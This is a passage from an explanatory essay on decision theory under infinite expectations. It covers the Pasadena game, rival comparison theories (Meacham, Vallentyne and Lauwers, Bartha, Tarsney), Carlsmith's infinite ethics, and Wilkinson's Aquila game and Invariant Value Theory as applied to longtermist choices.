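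The method therefore preserves stochastic equivalence, the principle that gambles giving the same probabilities to the same payoffs are equally good. Meacham finds it hard to see what else could matter to an agent who cares only about payoffs. The principle doesn't extend to gambles that merely share the same list of probability-weighted payoffs. In one of his examples, a gamble pays …, −32, −8, 0, 8, 32, … with probabilities …, 1/16, 1/8, 1/2, 1/8, 1/16, …, and a rival pays …, −48, −16, −2, 0, 16, … in the same states. For each gamble, multiplying the payoffs by their probabilities gives every integer once, yet the first gamble pays more in every state, and matching by rank correctly favors it.

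Ranking also preserves stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every payoff x, it has at least as great a chance of paying x or more, and for some x a greater chance. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) illustrates this with two tickets on a fair coin, one paying $1 on heads and the other $2 on tails. The second ticket does not dominate the first, because it pays nothing on heads. But it stochastically dominates the first, because it has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a greater chance of paying $2.

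Even with this repair, the Pasadena game can't be compared with a sure payoff of 0. The sure payoff's quantile function is zero everywhere, so the integral is just that of the Pasadena game's quantile function, whose positive and negative parts are both infinite. Meacham's full theory compares the two by applying Easwaran's principal values to the differences, which puts the game ahead of a sure 0 by ln 2. He extends this approach to a game with Pasadena-sized payoffs whose signs keep the running total moving between 1 and 2 without converging, and ranks that game above a sure 0 too. He admits that it is hard to find a principled argument for using principal values, and says that skeptics can accept matching by rank without them. Comparing the game with a sure payoff therefore raises the same dispute as giving it a value.

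### Rival theories of comparison

Vallentyne and Lauwers combine relative expectations with weak expectations. Bartha proposes a theory of "relative utilities" in *Making Do Without Expectations* (2016). Tarsney uses only stochastic dominance. In the table, c stands for any sure payoff.

| Theory | Altadena or Pasadena? | Pasadena or a sure c? | Pasadena or an identically distributed game? |
|---|---|---|---|
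| Relative expectations, matched by state | Altadena, by 1, if the tosses are the same | No verdict | No verdict for the heads and tails games |
| Relative expectations, matched by rank | Altadena, by 1 | No verdict | Equally good |
| Meacham's full theory | Altadena, by 1 | Pasadena if c is below ln 2 | Equally good |
| Vallentyne and Lauwers | Altadena, by 1 | Pasadena if c is below ln 2 | Equally good |
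| Bartha | Needs further preferences | Needs further preferences | Needs further preferences |
| Tarsney | Altadena | Either permitted | Either permitted |

Vallentyne and Lauwers compare two gambles by treating the state-by-state difference between them as a gamble and taking its weak expectation. Suppose we add the Pasadena payoffs to a St Petersburg ticket. The old and new tickets are both infinitely valuable, and the difference between them is a Pasadena game. That difference has no ordinary expected value, but its weak expectation is ln 2, so the new ticket is better by ln 2. The difference between the Pasadena game and a sure 0 is also the Pasadena game. If a sure 0 is worth 0, this method of comparison therefore also gives the game itself a value of ln 2.

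Their theory makes the heads game and the tails game equally good, because the averages of both approach ln 2 and the average difference therefore approaches zero. But they accept stochastic equivalence only for gambles with finite weak expectations. A theorem that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane published in 2009 shows why one might restrict the principle in this way. Let A be a St Petersburg ticket, and suppose one more coin is tossed after A's result is known. Ticket B pays twice what A pays if this coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails, while ticket C does the reverse. Like A, tickets B and C each pay 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. If all three tickets are equally good, it seems that exchanging two copies of A for B and C should be no improvement. But B and C together always pay 2 units more than two copies of A.

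Vallentyne and Lauwers conclude that St Petersburg gambles with the same distribution need not be equally good, and that some pairs are incomparable. On Meacham's view, such gambles are equally good, so A and B are too, but it doesn't follow that the difference between A and B, taken as a separate gamble, is worth 0. That gamble has infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses, so it is incomparable with 0, and two such gambles can add up to a sure 2.

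The average of B and C, which pays 3, 5, 9 and so on, is also better than either ticket. Vallentyne and Lauwers count this kind of case against stochastic dominance because, they argue, an average of two gambles should not beat both. Tarsney answers that they are generalizing from finite cases, and that averaging can produce a better gamble when expectations are infinite.

This dispute does not affect the Pasadena game. If A, B and C were Pasadena tickets, the average payoff of each over many plays would approach ln 2, so B and C together could not always pay 2 units more than twice A's payoff. Anyone who accepts weak expectations can therefore treat identically distributed Pasadena games as equally good without facing the exchange problem.

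Bartha intends his relative utilities to allow comparisons even between gambles with no well-defined value, including those that lack a weak expectation. Colyvan and Hájek think that his theory and relative expectation theory both go some way towards solving the problems, but that neither solves them all. Meacham objects that Bartha's theory gives no concrete advice without substantive assumptions about the agent's preferences, beyond the payoffs and their probabilities. If he is right, the theory can accommodate a preference for the Altadena game over the Pasadena game, but an agent can't use it on its own to decide whether to have that preference.

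Tarsney proposes that a choice is rationally permissible if and only if no available option stochastically dominates it. For any payoff, a dominating option gives an agent at least as good a chance of getting that much or more as the option it dominates. If she is offered a sure 100, the Pasadena game and the Altadena game, she may take the 100 or the Altadena game but not the Pasadena game. If the only options are two identically distributed Pasadena games, or the Pasadena game and the 100, she may choose either.

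Improving one option slightly shows that the last two permissions differ in kind. Adding 0.01 to every payoff of one of the identical games makes it dominate the other, so the agent must choose it. Raising the 100 to 100.01, or to any larger sum, still leaves her free to choose either option. The Pasadena game always has some chance of paying more than a given sure amount and some chance of paying less, so neither option dominates the other. Tarsney's rule therefore allows her to pay a million units for the game, although her chance of coming out ahead is about one in 25 million.

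Tarsney has a general reply to the worry that his rule permits too much. Suppose an agent can have 100 years of happy life for certain or a one in ten chance of 1,500. Neither option dominates. But suppose also that, whichever she chooses, a random and widely varying number of happy or unhappy years will be added to her total. The gamble can then give her a better chance of reaching every possible total, in which case his rule requires her to take it. Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total value in the world faces this kind of uncertainty. But he largely sets this uncertainty aside when discussing the Pasadena game, and without it his rule puts no limit on the price.

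## Does the problem affect moral decisions about infinite populations and the far future?

The total welfare of infinitely many people can depend on the order in which they are counted, just as the sum in the Pasadena game depends on the order of its terms. In *On infinite ethics*, Joe Carlsmith (2022) describes a world whose inhabitants have welfare levels of 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, 1/5 and so on. A total utilitarian ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare. Counting people in the order listed gives a sum of ln 2, but by the rearrangement theorem, counting them in a different order can give any other total. Carlsmith mentions the Pasadena game as the counterpart in decision theory.

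The Pasadena game and Carlsmith's world give the same series, but its terms represent different things. In the game, each term is a payoff multiplied by its probability, and only one of the payoffs will occur. In Carlsmith's world, nothing is uncertain. Every person exists, and each term is one person's total welfare. Ignoring improbable outcomes or averaging over many plays therefore does not help there.

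A fixed order of counting is also harder to justify for people than for coin tosses. Suppose we list everyone by name and always add up their welfare in that order. In one world the welfare levels on the list are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, and so on. In another world the same people have swapped some of these levels, so the list is 1, −1/2, −1/4, 1/3, −1/6, −1/8, and so on. The first total is about 0.693 and the second is about 0.347, so we would have to rank the first world higher, although the worlds differ only in who has which level. That ranking violates what Carlsmith calls agent-neutrality, the principle that two worlds are equally good if we can pair each person in one with a person in the other who has the same welfare, leaving no one out.

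In infinite worlds, agent-neutrality can conflict with the Pareto principle, which plays the role for people that dominance plays for states. Suppose every fourth person has a welfare of 1 and everyone else has 0, and we raise more people to 1 so that every second person has it. This helps infinitely many people and harms nobody, so by the Pareto principle it is an improvement. But both worlds contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can pair each person in one world with a person in the other who has the same welfare, and agent-neutrality makes the worlds equally good. Carlsmith's impression is that most writers give up agent-neutrality. That allows us to count people in a particular order, but we still need a reason to pick one. The Pareto principle doesn't rank the two lists above, because some people are better off on each.

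Carlsmith observes that people have no natural order, since we could sort them by height or by how much they like Voltaire, but that places plausibly do. Vallentyne and Kagan proposed comparing worlds by the welfare inside a region that expands steadily from any starting point. If the people in Carlsmith's world stand in a line, this method gives a total that depends on where they stand. The total halves if they rearrange themselves so that two people with negative welfare follow each person with positive welfare, though nobody is worse off. In Carlsmith's own example, pulling an infinite line of utopian planets an inch closer together would make up for adding any finite number of dystopias.

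Counting people in order of the absolute size of their welfare, largest first, would respect agent-neutrality and give a total of ln 2. But that rule fails for another of Carlsmith's worlds, in which infinitely many people have a welfare of 2 and infinitely many have −1. It places all the 2s before any of the −1s, so the sum never reaches the people at −1.

### How a small chance of the game spreads

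Even in a finite population, where the order of counting makes no difference, an agent who is uncertain about the future must still add across possible outcomes. Even a remote possibility of the Pasadena game can leave that sum undefined, as it did for Hájek's diner. An option's other possible outcomes can't change this, because they only add to expected gains and expected losses that are both already infinite. So if there is some chance that anyone will ever play the game for moral stakes, no option available today has an expected value.

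Hájek himself has described a version of the Pasadena game as physically impossible, but this gives it a probability of zero only if we have no doubt about the physics. Wilkinson considers a defence of such certainty. On some theories of evidence, a person's evidence includes everything she knows, so anything she knows to be false has a probability of zero. She might know a physical law that rules the game out. Or she might reason that people will play only finitely many of the infinitely many possible games, so this one won't be among them. The second argument seems too weak, since it would have to exclude every game without an expected value, and there are infinitely many of those too.

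Wilkinson also suggests that giving a whole distribution of outcomes a probability of zero may not be overconfident, even if doing so for a single possible outcome is. He concludes that the argument from the mere possibility of the game is inconclusive, and relies instead on a model of the far future.

### The Aquila game

Wilkinson's argument starts from three premises: the value of a life does not depend on when or where it is lived, outcomes are better the greater their total value, and options are better the greater their expected total value. In a 2022 working paper, Wilkinson presented the resulting problem as one for longtermism, the view that in many important decisions the best options are those that most improve the far future. Many longtermists rely on these premises, but if the premises implied that no option is better than any other, they would not support longtermism.

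He asks what value might arise after some distant time t, beyond which we can make no specific predictions. By then, people or their successors may live in many separate settlements. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, settlements far enough apart will eventually be unable to affect one another, so no local disaster can destroy them all. In the model, each settlement has a constant chance per year of founding another and a constant chance of dying out, and the chance of founding another is at least as large as the chance of dying out. Total value is proportional to the combined number of years that the settlements last. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, since the future may be one of misery.

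Wilkinson replaces the complicated distribution that results with a simpler one, which he calls the Aquila game. In the formula that Wilkinson gives, the probability density of a total value v is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|),

where a and b are positive constants. For large totals the density falls off as |v|^(−3/2). If b is 1, the total has about a 0.8% chance of being larger than 10,000 in one direction or the other, and about a 0.08% chance of being larger than 1,000,000. Making the total a hundred times larger makes it only ten times less likely, so the expected gains and the expected losses are both infinite. Every possible total is nevertheless finite.

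The settlement model produces tails of exactly this shape only if settlements die out and found new ones at equal rates. If they die out faster than they spread, the expected number of settlement-years is finite. If they spread faster, they have a positive probability of never all dying out, in which case the total is infinite, and Wilkinson sets infinite totals aside. But his argument doesn't require the rates to be exactly equal. With a single settlement at the start, the expected number of settlement-years is 1 divided by the gap between the death rate and the founding rate. An agent who thinks the gap is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some limit must average this expected number over gaps arbitrarily close to zero, and the average is infinite.

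Wilkinson answers three other doubts about the model. The first is that settlement might be unable to grow forever, but we don't know this, and the Aquila game gives no probability to an infinite total anyway. The second is that a physical catastrophe might strike every settlement at once. But physics may allow no such catastrophe, and that possibility is enough to give the future's value the Aquila game's tails. The third is that good and bad futures may not be equally likely. A skewed version of the game, with a constant a₁ for positive totals and a different constant a₂ for negative ones, allows for this and also has no expected value.

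The first doubt seems more serious than Wilkinson allows. Even if every possible total is finite, his model requires that the totals have no upper limit. Carlsmith notes that, on current science, the speed of light and entropy keep our causal influence finite. The universe's accelerating expansion, which isolates the settlements, also limits how many places anyone could reach. Unlimited settlement therefore seems to require new physics, such as the creation of "baby universes", which Wilkinson cites as a live possibility. His model is more detailed than simply supposing that someone might play the Pasadena game, but it still requires us to give some probability to unlimited value.

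### Five decisions

Wilkinson describes five choices to test theories that go beyond expected value. In each, the far future is an Aquila game or a skewed version of it.

| Decision | Options | Intuitive verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No Change | Two breakfast cereals, with the same prospects for the future | Equally good |
| Improving the Present | Save a child's life, adding a fixed value s to every outcome, or do nothing | Save the child |
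| Improving the Future | Campaign for better political institutions, making a positive future more likely, or don't | Campaign |
| Reducing Extinction Risk | Raise the probability of surviving to play the game, with extinction counted as 0, or do nothing | Intervene if the game is skewed towards good futures, but not if it is skewed towards bad ones |
| Multifarious Changes | Change several of these things at once, or do nothing | Depends on the details, but there should be one |

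Expected value theory gives no verdict in any of the five. Weak expectations do no better, although they handle the Pasadena game. The largest of n Aquila payoffs is typically around n² in size, so it alone moves the average by about n. The spread of the average therefore grows in proportion to the number of plays. Wilkinson describes the average of many plays as just as spread out as a single play, which is true of the Cauchy gamble but not of the Aquila game.

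Relative expectations, with payoffs matched by rank, give the intuitive answer in the first three cases. The two cereals have the same quantile function, saving the child raises the whole function by s, and campaigning also raises it. But the method fails when the options differ in the probability of survival. Let U be an option's total probability of a far future with positive value, and L its total probability of one with negative value. With b = 1, the payoff that has only a small probability u of being exceeded is about 0.68 U²/u², and the payoff that has the same probability of not being reached is about −0.68 L²/u². Raising the chance of survival increases both U and L, which raises the highest payoffs and lowers the lowest by amounts that grow as 1/u². The area between the two quantile functions is therefore infinite at both ends, with opposite signs.

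Meacham considered it a mild failing that relative expectations can't compare the Pasadena game with a sure 0. Wilkinson thinks the failing is serious if we face such a comparison whenever we can affect the risk of extinction.

### Sensitivity to risk, or invariant values

One remedy is to give up risk neutrality. An agent could rank outcomes by their total value but let utility rise ever more slowly as good outcomes get better, and fall ever more slowly as bad outcomes get worse. Wilkinson illustrates this with the square root of the total value. The square root doesn't slow the growth of utility quite enough, because √v × v^(−3/2) = 1/v, and the area under 1/v is infinite. With a cube root, the unskewed Aquila game has an expected utility of 0, and the theory can rank the options in all five cases.

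But a cube root doesn't remove the problem for every distribution. If we cube the Pasadena payoffs, taking the cube root restores the original series. As long as utility has no upper or lower limit, some gamble of this kind remains, so complete protection requires bounded utility. Wilkinson also objects that an attitude to risk chosen to avoid the problem may match nobody's own. He thinks we should learn the right attitude from simple cases where our judgments are clear. Choosing it to suit the distributions the future happens to present seems the wrong method. He adds that there are strong arguments for risk neutrality in ethics, such as John Harsanyi's theorem about aggregating the welfare of different people.

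His alternative, Invariant Value Theory, keeps risk neutrality. It leaves out a small probability ε at each end of the quantile function, integrates the rest, and then lets ε shrink to zero:

IV(A) = lim ∫ v_A(P) dP, from P = ε to P = 1 − ε.

Principal values cut off payoffs by their size, whereas invariant values cut them off by their rank. For the unskewed Aquila game, the gains and losses cancel at every ε, so its invariant value is 0. Adding s to every outcome gives s. These values settle the first two decisions. For the others, Wilkinson applies the same procedure to the difference between two options' quantile functions, which combines invariant values with relative expectations. When survival is at stake, the difference between options A and B is then approximately

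0.68 × [(U_A² − L_A²) − (U_B² − L_B²)] / ε.

If the future is more likely to be good than bad, raising the probability of survival makes this expression positive, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks. If the future is more likely to be bad, the expression is negative. Both results match intuition.

### Two objections

The theory violates Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. According to Independence, if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and a third option C is better than a coin toss between B and C. The violation arises from the squares in the last formula. Let A be a skewed Aquila game with a 55% chance of a positive total, and let B be a coin toss between 0 and a game with a 65% chance of a positive total. For A, U² − L² is 0.55² − 0.45² = 0.1. For B, it is 0.325² − 0.175² = 0.075, so A is better. Now let C be the unskewed Aquila game. A coin toss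 between A and C gives 0.525² − 0.475² = 0.05, and one between B and C gives 0.4125² − 0.3375² = 0.056. The ranking reverses, even though C is worth 0 and is equally likely in both tosses.

Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, defends his theory's violation of Independence by proving that a theory can obey Independence in every case only by breaking several other conditions, which he finds equally plausible as a group. If so, every theory in this area has to give up something attractive, and the violation doesn't count especially against his. But it does create a practical problem. An agent normally relies on Independence to ignore possibilities that her choice doesn't affect, and here she can't, because a chance of the Aquila game in the background may reverse her ranking.

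The other objection is that the order of summation is arbitrary. Invariant values are calculated by summing outwards from the median towards both ends at the same speed, but one could start elsewhere or approach the top twice as fast. Wilkinson answers that only his order always gives a symmetrical gamble the value at its center. He thinks this justifies the order, because someone who is neutral about risk should be indifferent between getting v for certain and a gamble spread symmetrically around v.

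This seems a good reason to treat the unskewed Aquila game as worth 0. It is less clear that it settles the value of a skewed game, which has no center of symmetry and whose value depends heavily on the order of summation. Suppose a game has a 51% chance of a positive total and a 49% chance of a negative one. If we leave out equal amounts of probability at the two ends, its value is plus infinity. If we leave out 10% more at the top than at the bottom, its value becomes minus infinity, because 0.51²/1.1 = 0.236 is less than 0.49² = 0.240. An imbalance this small leaves the Pasadena game's value at ln 2.

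### Present benefits against tiny chances

Because the differences in invariant value can be infinite, the theory implies that if the future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the probability of survival, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. It also implies that any increase in the probability that the future is good is better than any such benefit.

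Suppose the probability of survival is 50%, and survival brings a skewed Aquila game with a 51% chance of a positive total. An agent can either raise the probability of survival by one in a million or provide a certain benefit of a million units. For small ε, the first option is worth about 0.000000014/ε, so it is worth more than the second only when ε is below roughly one in 70 trillion. At that threshold, the best outcomes still included are worth around 10^26 units. The ranking therefore depends entirely on outcomes that are almost certain not to happen.

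Wilkinson calls the implication counterintuitive, but suspects that no faithful extension of expected value theory can avoid it. The improvement from a slightly better chance of survival resembles a St Petersburg game, which any risk-neutral theory must value above every finite amount. His earlier paper *In defence of fanaticism* argues that preferring a tiny chance of vast value to a modest certain benefit is more plausible than the alternatives. One of his objections to rejecting such preferences is that rankings would then depend on remote events that the choice doesn't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. But his own theory violates Independence, so its rankings depend in a somewhat similar way on possibilities that the choice doesn't affect, which weakens the contrast with theories that reject these preferences.

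Carlsmith distinguishes people who pursue tiny chances of very large finite rewards from those who pursue tiny chances of infinite ones. The first group still care how small the chance is and how much they must give up for it, while the second will give up any finite amount for any chance of an infinite reward. An agent who follows Invariant Value Theory behaves like the second group, even though every possible outcome has a finite value.

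Risk-sensitive utility avoids this result. With the cube root, a small rise in the probability of survival adds only a finite amount of expected utility, and a large enough present benefit adds more. Treating very small probabilities as zero also avoids it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists this among the replies to unbounded utility. In the example above, an agent who ignores the best and worst millionth of the distribution values the increase in survival at about 0.014 units, while one who ignores only the best and worst trillionth values it at about 14,000. The threshold therefore determines how much weight the future gets, although it made little difference to the value of the Pasadena game.

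Wilkinson acknowledges that the implication may not carry over to real decisions. The correct model of the future might have an ordinary expected value, or the range of plausible models might produce a distribution that even his theory can't handle. If the theory applies, its recommendations depend on whether a good future is more likely than a bad one. An agent who thinks a good future is 51% likely, given survival, must rank a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of survival above every finite benefit. If she lowers that probability to 49%, she must rank the same increase below every finite loss.
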